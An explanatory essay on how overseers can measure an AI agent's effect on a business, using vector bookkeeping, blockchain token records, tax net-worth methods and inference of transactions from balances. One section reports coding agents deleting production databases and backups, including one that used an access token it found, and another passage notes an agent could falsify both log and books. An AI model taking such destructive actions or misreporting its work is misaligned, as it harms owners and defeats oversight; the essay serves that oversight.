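The economist David Ellerman tackled the problem of valuation by keeping prices out of the books until the end. Earlier researchers, notably Yuji Ijiri in the 1960s, had tried to keep accounts in physical units, but their versions lost the balance sheet equation. Ellerman (2014), in *On Double-Entry Bookkeeping*, restates a method from 1982 that preserves it. Every account holds a vector, which is an ordered list of quantities with one place for each kind of asset. The equation

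*assets = liabilities + equity*

then holds separately in each place. Equity becomes a list of what the company owns minus what it owes.

Ellerman's example is a company that makes one widget from two half-widgets. Each vector in the table lists cash, widgets and half-widgets, in that order. Ellerman prices a widget at $100 and a half-widget at $40. The last column instead uses a widget price of $80, the cost of its parts.

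| Event | Assets | Liabilities | Equity | Equity, widgets at $100 | Equity, widgets at $80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening position | (9,000, 40, 50) | (10,000, 0, 0) | (−1,000, 40, 50) | $5,000 | $4,200 |
| Uses 30 half-widgets | (0, 0, −30) | | (0, 0, −30) | −$1,200 | −$1,200 |
| Makes 15 widgets | (0, 15, 0) | | (0, 15, 0) | +$1,500 | +$1,200 |
| Sells 15 widgets for $1,500 | (1,500, −15, 0) | | (1,500, −15, 0) | $0 | +$300 |
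| Repays $800 of a loan | (−800, 0, 0) | (−800, 0, 0) | | $0 | $0 |
| Closing position | (9,700, 40, 20) | (9,200, 0, 0) | (500, 40, 20) | $5,300 | $4,500 |

To value a vector, Ellerman multiplies each quantity by its price and adds the results. The closing equity at the first set of prices is 500 + 40 × $100 + 20 × $40 = $5,300. (The table uses plus and minus signs for brevity. Ellerman's double entry puts increases and decreases on opposite sides of each account, and Ellerman shows that the two forms give the same result.)

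The company gains $300 whether widgets are valued at $100 or $80, but the price determines when the gain appears. At $100, it all appears when the company makes the widgets, and at $80, when it sells them. The totals agree only because the company sold as many widgets as it made. If it had sold none, the gain would still be $300 with widgets at $100, but zero with widgets at $80. The physical entries are the same in both cases, so an auditor can see that the difference comes entirely from the price.

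The gift shop's net effect in this form, with the advertising debt subtracted from cash, is

*(−$315, 15 candles, 0 sets of packaging, 5 baskets)*

Applying the three sets of prices discussed earlier gives minus $55, minus $185 or plus $10. Two overseers who disagree about the value of a basket can still agree on the vector. If no entry in the vector were negative, they wouldn't need prices to know that the shop had lost nothing, as long as no asset had a negative price. Here the first entry is negative and two others are positive, so the sign of the total depends on the prices.

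Ellerman's vector form lacks one check that ordinary books have. Ordinary books won't balance if a bookkeeper enters only half of an assembly at cost. In the vector form, the equation holds for each asset separately, so a bookkeeper could record 20 new baskets, forget the 40 candles, and still have a ledger that balances. McCarthy's database can catch this error because it links what a conversion produces to what it consumes. An overseer would do well to keep both the link and the separate quantities.

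### When a coding agent deletes data

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026), engineer Alexey Grigorev describes a loss that did not appear as a payment. On February 26, 2026, he was using the coding agent Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent was running Terraform, which builds and removes cloud infrastructure using a state file that lists what already exists. The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform started to build everything again.

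Grigorev stopped the process and told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates. While it worked, Grigorev copied the old state file to the new machine. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one and ran Terraform's "destroy" command. But the old file listed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, a course platform, and the command deleted them, including a database with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, and its automatic backups.

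The command would have been the same with either state file, so an auditor who saw only its text couldn't tell whether the agent had removed some hour-old duplicates or an entire platform.

A payment log would have been even less help. Cloud customers typically pay for servers by the hour, so destroying them would, if anything, have reduced the bill. The only cost Grigorev mentions is a better support contract, which added about 10% to the cloud bill. That paid for help with the recovery and is unrelated to the value of the data. Students had supplied their homework for free, so valuing the database at what Grigorev had paid for its contents would have put the loss at zero. The same problem arises with anything a business makes or collects for itself. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that reportedly erased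 months of work on a finished season, which would have involved wages but no purchase price.

AWS found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Comparing the platform on Thursday afternoon with its state on Saturday would therefore show little change, while comparing it with Friday morning would show a major loss of data. After the restoration, one table held 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev gives no count from before the deletion, so we can't tell from that number alone whether every row came back.

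Counting data also differs from counting candles because a copy is as good as the original. Deleting one of three copies does almost no harm, but deleting the last one destroys the data. An overseer therefore has to count the copies that someone could restore. A test restore is about as close as data gets to a stock count, and Grigorev now runs one every night. An automated process builds a fresh database from the latest backup and runs a query that counts the rows in a table.

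The people involved in a deletion may not know at first whether it is final. In April 2026, an agent found an access token on a user's machine and used it to delete a live data volume at the hosting company Railway. The OECD incident entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss at PocketOS, a rental management platform. But Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026), says the backups had only looked unavailable and the company recovered all the customer's data. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions through the route the agent used. During that delay, a list of the customer's assets should still include the data, with a note that it is scheduled for deletion.

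### Tokens that change without a transfer

These problems can also arise on blockchains, even though anyone can check their public records. On the Ethereum blockchain, a token is a balance that a program called a contract keeps for each account. Contracts also emit events, which are log entries for outside software to read. Software can work out an account's holdings by adding up its transfer events, but this again calculates a position from a list of actions.

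*ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015), the common standard for such tokens, allows a contract to create (mint) or destroy (burn) tokens without emitting a Transfer event. It requires the event ("MUST") when tokens move between accounts, even if the amount is zero. When a contract creates tokens, it only recommends the event ("SHOULD"), with an all-zero address as the sender. It has no rule about destroying tokens.

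Many contracts do more than the standard requires. OpenZeppelin's ready-made token code, for example, emits a transfer event for both minting and burning. ERC-721, the standard for one-of-a-kind tokens, also has a gap, because it lets a contract mint tokens without emitting a transfer event while it is being set up. The Ethereum proposal *ERC-721 Balance indexing via Transfer event* would remove that exception.

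Adding up an agent's token transfers gives the wrong balance when a conversion isn't recorded as a transfer. For example, a user who deposits ether, Ethereum's own currency, into the wrapped ether contract gets the same amount of a token that other contracts can handle more easily, but the contract records a Deposit, not a Transfer. If an agent wraps 10 ether and sends four of the resulting tokens to someone else, its transfers add up to minus four, when it actually has six tokens. To avoid this error, *Modern Portfolio Theory in the Crypto-Wilderness* (2026) turns each deposit into an artificial transfer from the zero address, and each withdrawal into a transfer to it.

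Pooled tokens are harder to follow, because a balance can change when its owner does nothing. The staking protocol Lido pools ether that users stake, meaning that they lock it up to help run the network and earn rewards. They receive a token called stETH in return. *Money in Motion* (2025) gives the formula for an account's balance:

*balance = account's shares × total ether in the pool ÷ total shares*

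An account with 100 of the 1,000 shares in a pool of 1,000 ether has 100 stETH. When rewards raise the pool to 1,010 ether, the account has 101 stETH. The contract changes only the totals, since updating every account separately would cost too much, and it emits one event that contains the new totals but doesn't list any holders. This update normally happens once a day.

Lido describes the missing transfer events as the token's one departure from ERC-20. That is debatable, since no account has sent anything to another and the standard recommends but doesn't require an event when new tokens are created. Either way, an overseer who adds up transfers will miss every reward. Tracking the shares, which don't change when rewards arrive, and calculating the balance from the latest totals works better. This takes extra work for the early history, because the contract began logging share transfers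 later than ordinary transfers, as *Money in Motion* found.

The amount in an event can also be wrong. *Count of Monte Crypto* (2024), a study of services that move tokens between blockchains, describes "reflection tokens", whose logged amounts depend partly on the total supply and can differ from what the sender intended. A malicious contract could log any number, although the study found no such case among the tokens it examined.

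Software can recognize a conversion when contracts log both halves of it. *Token Composition* (2024) searched Ethereum's transfer events for two patterns. In one, an account deposits a token with a contract, which mints a new one. In the other, the contract burns the new token and returns the original. The search found 4,032,033 such pairs. As in McCarthy's conversions, an outflow and an inflow belong together, but the researchers had to infer the link from the pattern.

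Tokens are easier for an overseer to count than physical goods, because ERC-20 requires every contract to report an account's current balance in response to a single query. *Modern Portfolio Theory in the Crypto-Wilderness* uses balances on the blockchain to check the holdings it reconstructs from transfers. A mismatch shows that some event is missing or wrong, but not which one.

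## Working backward from changes in net worth

An overseer can list what a business owns and owes at two dates and work backward from the difference, instead of adding up actions. Tax investigators have done this since at least the early 1930s, because they often deal with people who kept no books, kept false ones, or won't hand them over. The IRS's *Methods of Proof* (2024), part of the US tax authority's manual for criminal investigators, recommends direct evidence where possible, such as a client's record of a payment that the taxpayer left out of a return. Direct evidence works well for someone with a few large sources of income, but nobody can trace all the small sums a bar takes from hundreds of customers. For such cases, the IRS describes several indirect methods, which infer a person's income from what they did with the money.

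The best known of these is the net worth method. Prosecutors first used it to back up direct evidence of unreported income, in cases such as Al Capone's. By the 1950s they were using it in ordinary tax cases. Tax authorities still teach it. *Net Worth Analysis* (McCurry, 2024), a course for the OECD, presents it as a way to measure income from illicit sources.

### The net worth method

If someone is $300,000 richer at the end of a year than at the start, the money must have come from somewhere. Investigators calculate the increase, adjust it for spending and untaxed receipts, and compare the result with the tax return. The US Justice Department's *Criminal Tax Manual* (2008 edition) gives this simplified example:

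| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Assets at the end of the year | $650,000 |
| Subtract debts | −$200,000 |
| Closing net worth | $450,000 |
| Subtract opening net worth | −$150,000 |
| Increase in net worth | $300,000 |
| Add personal spending | +$100,000 |
| Subtract receipts that are not taxable income | −$50,000 |
| Estimated taxable income | $350,000 |
| Subtract income reported on the tax return | −$125,000 |
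| Unreported income | $225,000 |

Investigators add personal spending because money spent on rent or holidays was still income, even though it left no asset. They subtract gifts, inheritances and other receipts that made the person richer but weren't taxable. They don't need to subtract a loan if they have found the debt, because the loan raises assets and debts by the same amount.

Up to the estimate of income, this formula is nearly the same as the one for net effect. Personal spending corresponds to what the owner took out, and a gift or inheritance to what the owner put in. The last step has no counterpart in that formula and leaves a remainder, the part of the measured change that the recorded actions and known causes don't explain. Prosecutors then have to argue that the remainder was taxable income.

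A training example in the same manual shows why watching a bank account is not enough. During 2004, a bar owner's bank balance fell from $2,200 to zero, while the owner's net worth rose from $42,950 to $107,312. The owner had bought land and a building for $90,000, with $40,000 still owed on the mortgage, and had paid off $12,000 of an earlier debt. The tax return showed taxable income of $2,439, but the investigators calculated $47,212.74 after all the adjustments.

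### When the money has been spent

The net worth method is awkward for someone who spends everything and ends the year no richer. For such people, investigators can use the expenditures method, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Tax Manual* (2001) describes as essentially the same calculation in a different layout. Leaving out tax deductions, the formula is:

*unreported income = spending − money from untaxed sources − reported income*

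Suppose a person spends $90,000 in a year on rent, travel and meals. During that year their savings fall from $20,000 to $5,000, a relative gives them $10,000, and they report $40,000 of income on their tax return. The money drawn from savings, the gift and the reported income cover $65,000 of the spending, which leaves $25,000 unexplained. The net worth method gives the same answer by starting with the change in net worth (−$15,000), adding the $90,000 of spending, and subtracting the $10,000 gift and the $40,000 of reported income.

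The expenditures method saves some work, since investigators can leave out assets that didn't change. But they still need to know what the person had at the start. Otherwise, they could mistake money from old savings for new income.

An overseer could use the same reasoning to look for unrecorded receipts. If an agent paid out $900 in a month when it had only $700 of known funds, the other $200 came from a sale, a loan or some other source missing from the records. But when calculating the agent's result, the overseer should add back only the money that the owner took out, not all of the agent's spending. A taxpayer who pays for a holiday is enjoying income, but computing credit that an agent uses up is a cost to its owner.

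### Adding up bank deposits

The bank deposits method starts from the observation that a person can do only three things with money: spend it, deposit it, or keep it as cash. The IRS therefore estimates income before expenses as

*income = deposits + cash spending + increase in cash on hand − deposits that are not income*

The last term matters because a person can deposit the same money more than once. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Tax Manual* (2001) gives the example of a person who earns $25,000, including $10,000 in cash, and deposits it all. During the year, the person withdraws $7,000 in cash and later redeposits it. Deposits total $32,000, so investigators have to subtract the $7,000 to get the person's income.

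If the person had withdrawn $12,000 and investigators didn't know what happened to it, they would subtract only $10,000. The person deposited only $10,000 in cash, so at most that much could have been withdrawn money going back in. The other $2,000 could still be deposited the following year.

Cash spending can cause the same kind of double counting. In *United States v. Caserta* (1952), Judge Goodrich imagined a man who withdraws $500 and uses some of it to buy an overcoat and a suit for $100 each. Counting both the withdrawal and the purchases would put his spending at $700. The government had made this mistake with Caserta's finances, and the appeals court ordered a new trial.

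The Justice Department's full example starts with deposits of $100,675 and removes $6,900 that was not income:

| Deposits that were not income | Amount |
|---|---|
| Transfers from the person's other accounts | $1,500 |
| Bad checks deposited a second time | $200 |
| Money borrowed | $1,000 |
| Repayment of money the person had lent | $500 |
| Gift and inheritance | $2,200 |
| Other | $1,500 |

This leaves $93,775. Investigators add $10,200 of cash spending and $5,100 of income that never reached the bank, for a total of $109,075. They then subtract $21,000 of business expenses and $15,675 of personal deductions and exemptions to get taxable income of $72,400. The person reported $41,000, so $31,400 was unreported.

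Loans are on this list because a deposit shows the money received but not the debt. An overseer who totals the deposits in a shop's accounts has to subtract the same items, along with refunds from suppliers. If an account mixes several people's money, courts have separate rules for tracing whose money is left.

Investigators often can't identify every deposit. In *United States v. Slutsky* (1973), a case against the owners of a resort hotel, about $8.6 million of the deposits counted as income were unidentified. Investigators had checked nearly every item over $1,000 and a random sample of 1,447 smaller ones. Almost everything they checked was income, and the court let them treat the rest as income too. In *Kirsch v. United States* (1949), the investigator knew that some deposits weren't income but counted them all. The appeals court reversed the conviction.

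When the source of money is uncertain, investigators can sometimes estimate a minimum income. One lawyer had deposited about $39,000 in unexplained checks. The government assumed that the checks were clients' settlements, from which the lawyer's fee was either 20% or a third. It counted only 20% as income, or about $7,800; the higher rate would have given $13,000. A minimum like this may be enough for an overseer who needs to know whether an agent took in at least a certain amount.

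### Holland v. United States

The leading case on the net worth method is *Holland v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1954. Marion Holland and his wife had bought a hotel, bar and restaurant and run them as the Holland House. The government put their net worth at $19,152.59 at the start of 1946, based on cash of $2,153.09 plus stock that had cost $29,650, minus debts of $12,650.50. Over the next three years, their net worth apparently rose by $113,185.32, after corrections for some untaxed income and personal expenses. They reported taxable income of $31,265.92, which left $81,919.40 unexplained.

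The government had found no specific false entries in the couple's books. In a passage quoted in the *Criminal Tax Manual*, the Court concluded that the books were "more consistent than truthful", since income had disappeared before anyone recorded it. Double-entry bookkeeping does not detect income that was never recorded.

The Hollands replied that the government had missed $113,000 in cash. They said they had saved most of it before 1933 and kept it, largely in $100 bills, in a canvas bag, a suitcase and a metal box. They said they had not touched it until 1946, when they started buying property with it. If that was true, their opening net worth was $132,152.59, and it rose by only $185.32 over the three years.

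Nobody could count the cash after the fact, so the government relied on evidence of how the couple had lived. During the 1920s and 1930s they lost a café business, ran up $35,000 in debts that they never paid, and lost their furniture over an unpaid balance of $92.20. Tax returns going back to 1913 showed too little income for them to have saved much. They had also paid for improvements to the hotel in installments and with small bills. The jury acquitted Marion Holland for 1946 and 1947 but convicted both spouses for 1948, when their net worth rose by about $32,000 and they reported less than a third of that. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions.

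However, the Court called the method "so fraught with danger for the innocent" that judges must examine its use closely. An honest person whose money came from hidden savings, gifts or loans may be unable to reconstruct that history years later. Investigators may quote the parts of a taxpayer's statement that help them and ignore the rest. Even if they prove an increase over several years, they may not know which year it belongs to. The Court also worried that jurors who see the figures in charts might accept them without considering the evidence behind them.

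To guard against these errors, the Court required the government to establish the opening net worth with reasonable certainty, though not with mathematical precision. The government must also check relevant leads from the taxpayer if it reasonably can and if they would establish innocence. If it doesn't, the judge may treat the leads as true. Investigators had not checked the Hollands' story that some of the cash came from selling two cafés in the 1920s and exchanging gold in 1933. The Court accepted the failure to check because other evidence strongly suggested that, even if the couple had received that money, they no longer had it in 1946.

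The government also needed evidence that the increase came from taxable income, which it provided by showing a likely source. The hotel's business had apparently grown, but its reported profits had fallen to about a quarter of the previous owner's. The Hollands had destroyed the cash register tapes, and in 1948 alone they had bought more than $12,500 of restaurant supplies with unrecorded cash from the register.

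Four years later, in *United States v. Massei* (1958), the Court qualified this last condition by holding that the government doesn't have to show a likely source if it rules out every possible source of untaxed income. Taken literally, that would be an endless task, but in *United States v. Hiett* (1978) an appeals court held that a thorough investigation that finds no untaxed source is enough when the taxpayer offers no leads, so the strength of such a case depends on how thoroughly the investigators looked.

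An overseer who wants to know how a shop is doing doesn't need proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but still has to work out what caused a change in net worth. An unexplained $500 in the shop's account could be from a sale that the agent didn't record, or it could be a payment from the owner's other business, which is not a gain to the shop.

### Errors in the opening position

The Hollands' hoard mattered so much because the calculation does nothing to shrink an error in the opening position. If investigators overlook something at the start but count it, or whatever it paid for, at the end,

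*calculated gain = closing position − (true opening position − amount overlooked)*

*= true gain + amount overlooked*

Suppose the taxpayer in the Justice Department's simplified example also had $60,000 in a safe at the start of the year and used it to buy some of the listed assets. The true opening net worth is then $210,000 instead of $150,000, and unreported income falls from $225,000 to $165,000. An error that is small compared with net worth can be large compared with the gain. If a business has a net worth of $1 million, an opening figure that is 2% too low adds $20,000 to its result, enough to make a $10,000 loss look like a $10,000 gain.

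Leaving an unchanged asset off both lists doesn't affect the calculated change in net worth. If a person bought stock for $10,000 before the period and still holds it at the end, its value at cost is $10,000 on both lists, so it adds nothing to the difference. Courts have let investigators put a dash in place of an unknown amount of cash if the evidence showed that the amount stayed constant or increased.

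An error in net worth at a date between the start and end of the period moves income from one year to another. If investigators miss $10,000 of net worth at the end of the first year, that year's gain is $10,000 too low. The second year starts from the same figure, so its gain is $10,000 too high. The two-year total is still right, but the Court warned in *Holland* that someone could be convicted for the wrong year.

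When investigators can't establish how much cash someone had, they can sometimes calculate the most it could have been. In an IRS example, a person had $105,000 available from all sources over six years and spent $50,000 of it on living expenses, leaving at most $55,000 to add to net worth. At the end of that period, the person's net worth was $72,000, not counting cash on hand, but this included a house bought earlier for $20,000. The other $52,000 must have come out of the $55,000, so the person had no more than $3,000 in cash. The limit would be higher if the $105,000 left out a source of money, such as an unknown inheritance.

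Reconstructing a past financial position can take years. In *United States v. Terrell* (1985), about 20 investigators worked for three and a half years. They contacted 30 banks, interviewed nearly 300 potential witnesses, and traced more than 70 assets that Terrell had bought and sold. A shop owner can avoid most of this work by counting everything before the agent starts.

### Cost and market value

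The tax method normally records an asset at what the person paid for it. If a taxpayer buys a house for $350,000 and it is now worth $600,000, the *Criminal Tax Manual* still counts it at $350,000. Investigators want to measure the person's income, and the price paid is evidence of that. If they used the market value, the $250,000 increase would look like hidden earnings, although the owner hasn't sold the house and owes no income tax on it.

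Investigators make exceptions for some property. They record property received as payment for work at its market value, because that is the amount of income. They record inherited property at its value when the previous owner died.

Mixing cost and retail values creates false income. Some shopkeepers list their stock at retail prices on their tax returns, and the IRS warns investigators not to copy those figures. In the bar example, the merchandise grew from $7,500 to $12,500 at cost. If the owner had listed it at twice its cost, it would have appeared to grow from $15,000 to $25,000, adding $5,000 of false income to the calculation.

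However, cost can be a bad guide to what an agent achieved. If an agent buys a $1,000 machine for $600, its owner is better off by $400, but valuing the machine at cost shows no gain until someone sells it. It also shows no loss if the agent pays $1,000 for a machine worth $600. A standard instruction for California juries, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2842. Determining Income* (2023), values each item at what it was worth when the person acquired it. Read literally, that would count both the gain and the loss, but it would still ignore later price changes.

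An agent that trades can also change its result at cost by choosing what to sell. Suppose it buys two shares for $100 each, and one rises to $130 while the other falls to $60. If it sells the first, it shows a gain of $30. If it sells the second, it shows a loss of $40. At market value, the owner has lost $10 either way. If the unrealized gain is the market value of what the owner still holds minus its cost, the two results fit together as follows:

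*gain at market value = gain at cost + change in unrealized gain*

After the agent sells the share that rose, it has a realized gain of $30 and an unrealized loss of $40 on the other share, for a net loss of $10. An owner who paid the agent a percentage of its gains, with holdings valued at cost, would reward it for selling winners and keeping losers.

Market value has the opposite weakness, because it includes price changes that the agent did not cause. An agent that looks after a house while its price rises by $250,000 has not earned that amount. An overseer can report the gain at cost and the change in unrealized gain separately if the assets have a reliable market price. Most shares have one, but half-used packaging and holiday baskets in January do not.

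### The gift shop without its log

Suppose the gift shop's agent kept no log, or kept one the owner doesn't trust. The owner's bank statement shows the $1,000 that went into the shop at the start, when it had no stock or debts. At the end of the month, the shop's bank balance is $885, and an overseer counts 15 loose candles in good condition and five baskets.

The supplier's invoices and the contents of one opened basket give the same costs as before, $10 for a candle and $22 for a basket, so the goods come to $260. The overseer then asks the shop's suppliers and the advertising firm what it owes them, and learns of the $200 bill. The owner has neither added nor withdrawn money since the start, so

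*net effect = ($885 + $260 − $200) − $1,000 = −$55*

This answer is correct and accounts for the broken candles and the unpaid advertising, but the overseer could easily have got it wrong. If the overseer had missed the advertising bill, which wouldn't appear in any count of the shelves, the result would have been a gain of $145. If six unlisted candles had been on the shelf before the agent started, the closing count would have included an extra $60 of goods, and the loss of $55 would have looked like a gain of $5.

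The bank deposits method gives the same total. The shop deposited $525. The IRS calculates the cost of the goods that are gone by adding purchases to the opening stock and subtracting the closing stock, which here gives $0 + $640 − $260 = $380. Subtracting this and the $200 of advertising from $525 leaves −$55. Someone still has to count the goods on the shelves to find the closing stock, so this method needs more than bank records.

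The last step of the tax method is to compare the result with what the agent reported. If the agent claimed a profit of $195 but left out the breakage and the advertising, the unexplained remainder is minus $250. The overseer can then treat the agent's explanations as leads to check. If the agent reports that five candles broke, the overseer can look for the pieces, and can ask the advertising firm to confirm its bill.

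Without such leads, the overseer knows the total but not which actions produced it. If no candles had broken, and the agent had sold the 15 baskets for $500 and five loose candles for $25, the shop would still have ended the month with $885 in the bank, 15 candles and five baskets on the shelf, and a $200 debt. The agent's net effect would still be minus $55. The owner can't tell from the opening and closing lists whether the shop lost $50 to breakage or sold candles for half of what they cost, and needs more evidence to prevent the next loss.

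## Inferring missing entries from balances

The gift shop ends up with the same cash, goods and debt whether five candles broke or someone stole them. In *Inferring Transactions from Financial Statements*, Arya, Fellingham and colleagues (2000) worked out which sets of transactions could have produced a given set of balances, and which of those a reader should consider most likely. They start from the equation *Ay = x*, where *y* is the list of unknown transaction amounts, *x* is the list of changes in the account balances, and *A* is a table showing which accounts each transaction affects.

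### Seven transactions and six accounts

Their example is a company that starts with 10 in cash. It ends with 2 in cash, 4 in inventory (goods for sale) and 6 in plant (buildings and equipment). It reports sales of 10, a cost of goods sold of 5 and general expenses of 3. The reader knows which seven types of transaction took place, but not their amounts:

| Account | Buy inventory | Buy plant | Pay expenses | Sell for cash | Hand over goods sold | Depreciation to inventory | Depreciation to expenses | Change |
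|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | | | | −8 |
| Inventory | +1 | | | | −1 | +1 | | +4 |
| Plant | | +1 | | | | −1 | −1 | +6 |
| Sales | | | | −1 | | | | −10 |
| Cost of goods sold | | | | | +1 | | | +5 |
| Expenses | | | +1 | | | | +1 | +3 |

Depreciation is the plant's gradual loss of value. Accountants add depreciation from making goods to the cost of those goods, so value moves from plant to inventory. They record other depreciation as an expense.

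Each row of the table is an equation. The cash row, for example, means that sales minus the three kinds of payment equals −8. Each column has one +1 and one −1 because double entry records every transaction twice. The minus sign on sales is a convention that makes the last column add up to zero.

Because the columns cancel, any one row follows from the other five. That leaves five useful equations for seven unknowns.

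The same information fits in a drawing. Each account is a point, and each transaction is an arrow from the account that value leaves to the account it enters. A single arrow connects sales to the rest of the drawing, so that transaction must be 10. A single arrow also leads to cost of goods sold, so that one must be 5. But five arrows connect the other four accounts, which leaves more than one route between them. Liang (2026), in *Three Entropy Measures of Double-Entry Bookkeeping Graph Classification Structure*, quotes a rule for counting the extra routes, called loops:

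*types of transaction = accounts − 1 + loops*

Here 7 = 6 − 1 + 2, so there are two independent loops.

### Why balances can't reveal a loop

A loop is a path that leaves an account and returns to it without using any arrow twice. The path may follow an arrow backward, which means reducing that transaction.

One loop links cash, plant and inventory. Suppose the company spends 1 more on plant and 1 less on inventory, and moves 1 more of depreciation from plant to inventory. Cash is unchanged because the two changes in spending offset each other. Plant gains 1 and loses 1, and so does inventory. The other loop links cash, plant and expenses. In this loop, the company spends 1 more on plant, pays 1 less in expenses, and charges 1 more of depreciation to expenses.

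If *a* is the amount of depreciation that goes to inventory and *b* is the amount that goes to expenses, every possible answer has the form

*y = (9 − a, 6 + a + b, 3 − b, 10, 5, a, b)*

with the transactions in the same order as in the table. Any values of *a* and *b* give exactly the same balances. More precise balances wouldn't help, since a loop changes each of them by exactly zero.

The reader in this example has the sales and expense figures, but an overseer of an agent may have only opening and closing positions, as in the net worth method. The overseer then has to merge sales, cost of goods sold and expenses into a single owner's equity account. With four accounts and seven transactions, there are four loops. Even the sales figure is then uncertain, because the company could have sold 1 more and spent 1 more on expenses and still ended with the same positions.

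### The best guess

To choose among the possible answers, Arya and colleagues give the reader a prior, a set of expectations formed before seeing the accounts. The reader expects the seven amounts to be (7, 9, 1, 10, 5, 1, 2). These amounts don't fit the accounts because they would leave 3 in cash instead of 2.

The reader treats each expectation as equally uncertain and assumes that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Under those assumptions, the best guess is the possible answer closest to the prior, measured by the sum of squared differences:

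*(2 − a)² + (a + b − 3)² + (2 − b)² + (a − 1)² + (b − 2)²*

Sales and cost of goods sold drop out because they already match the prior. At the minimum, a small change in *a* or *b* makes no difference to the sum, which gives two equations:

*3a + b = 6*
*a + 3b = 7*

The solution is *a* = 1.375 and *b* = 1.875, so the best guess is

*y = (7.625, 9.25, 1.125, 10, 5, 1.375, 1.875)*

The decimals make this estimate look more certain than it is. The amounts (0, 18, 0, 10, 5, 9, 3) fit the accounts equally well, with plant purchases nearly twice as high. The estimate for those purchases is 9.25 only because the reader expected about 9. The balances correct the reader's expectations where the two conflict, but they can't do so around a loop, where the amounts can change without changing any balance.

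In this example, the accounts remove all uncertainty about sales and cost of goods sold. They halve the variance (a measure of uncertainty) for plant purchases and reduce it to three eighths of its original value for the other four amounts. These fractions don't depend on the balances, so an auditor can calculate them in advance and see where another record would help.

### Activity that leaves no balance behind

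If the gift shop's agent buys candles and returns them for a full refund, the shop's cash and stock end up where they started. The owner can work out the net effect from the balances without knowing whether this happened once or a hundred times. If the supplier charges a fee for each return, the owner can also work out the number of returns. For example, if the fee is $5 and the shop has paid $40 in such fees, the agent made eight returns.

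A partial log can have the opposite weakness. If it lists every purchase and refund but omits a $200 advertising debt, the owner can determine the gross activity between cash and goods but not whether the shop made money.

A real example is payments between agents through x402, a system for automated payments such as a fraction of a cent for each use of an online service. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counted 432,913 x402 payments through one contract on the Base blockchain, totaling only $130,171. Most of that money moved on a single day, largely in circles. Addresses that passed on at least 95% of what they received accounted for at least $43,586, or 42% of that day's volume. Although the log shows these transfers, adding them up would greatly overstate the business done.

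Circular payments can be hard to tell from real ones. According to *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026), the usual warning signs include automation, high volume and identical amounts, all of which are normal for an agent buying a service at a fixed price. A shared source of funds is better evidence that one party controls both sides. Timing may also help, since real demand tends to vary while a script can pay at perfectly regular intervals.

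### How one outside record removes a loop

Suppose the reader also learns from the company's equipment register that total depreciation was 4. Plant rose by a net 6 despite depreciation of 4, so the company must have bought 10. Only one loop remains, and the best guess becomes (7.25, 10, 0.75, 10, 5, 1.75, 2.25). An invoice showing plant purchases of 10 would have had the same effect.

A receipt showing sales of 10 would add no information, because the balances already settle that amount. Which entries a partial log contains therefore matters more to an auditor than how many. Inventory purchases of 8 and expense payments of 1 are enough to settle all seven amounts, because each entry belongs to a different loop. A log of four entries could still leave some amounts in a loop unsettled if it covered only sales, cost of goods sold, inventory purchases and depreciation to inventory.

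### When an event is missing from the list

All of this assumes that the reader has listed every type of transaction. Suppose an overseer of the gift shop lists four: buying goods for cash, selling goods for cash, delivering those goods to customers, and buying advertising on credit. The payment processor confirms sales of $525, and the bank balance has fallen by $115, so purchases must be $640. Goods worth $260 remain, so the overseer concludes that the goods sold had cost $380.

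The true figure is $330, because $50 worth of candles broke. The overseer's list leaves out breakage and has no loops, so it gives a single answer, $380, which fits every balance but is wrong. Adding breakage to the list creates a loop, because breakage and sales both move value from goods to a cost. The overseer can then correctly conclude only that the two add up to $380.

The amounts will usually fit the balances even when a transaction is missing from the list, because some set of amounts can reproduce any changes in the balances as long as the arrows connect all the accounts. An impossible amount can reveal the error. If the owner had added $700 without telling the overseer, purchases would come out at minus $60. But an unreported deposit of $300 would put purchases at $340, which is wrong but plausible.

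A large departure from the prior is another warning. *Notes on Bayesian updating from financial statements* extends the method to cases where the reader is more certain about some transactions than others. In its example, the reader expects one depreciation charge to be 15, with a standard deviation of 1, but the updated estimate is about 0.24. This is a shift of nearly 15 standard deviations, and the formula has no check for shifts that large. An auditor who sees one should ask whether the prior was wrong or the list was incomplete.

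### Checking a log against the balances

An auditor who has a log and balances can look for entries that don't match the balances. *Double Entry Bookkeeping and Error Correction* (Arya, Fellingham and colleagues, 1996) gives the example of a company that issues shares for $100, buys equipment for $80, earns $30 in cash and records $20 of depreciation. The company should then have $50 in cash and $80 of equipment before depreciation.

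If the books show $92 of equipment and everything else agrees, the equipment balance is wrong by $12. If the log leaves out the equipment purchase, the cash and equipment balances both differ from the log by $80, which identifies the missing entry. The paper proves that this method can locate any single error and detect any two errors, as long as no two types of transaction affect the same pair of accounts.

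Checking a log against balances can miss some errors. If someone overstates a sale by $10 and changes both affected balances to match, the log and the books still agree. An agent that writes both the log and the books could therefore pass the check with false figures, so the balances should come from a bank or a stock count.

The condition about pairs of accounts matters for the gift shop because a sale and a deposit from the owner both increase cash and equity, so a $200 mismatch in those two accounts could come from either. Recording the owner's deposits in a separate account makes it possible to tell them apart.

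### Bounds from limits

An auditor who has no good prior can still calculate the lowest and highest possible amounts. In the seven-transaction example, it is enough to assume that none of the amounts is negative. A limit on spending narrows the ranges further:

| Transaction | Best guess | Range with no spending limit | Range if plant purchases can't exceed 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy inventory | 7.625 | 0 to 9 | 5 to 9 |
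| Buy plant | 9.25 | 6 to 18 | 6 to 10 |
| Pay expenses | 1.125 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Sell for cash | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hand over goods sold | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Depreciation to inventory | 1.375 | 0 to 9 | 0 to 4 |
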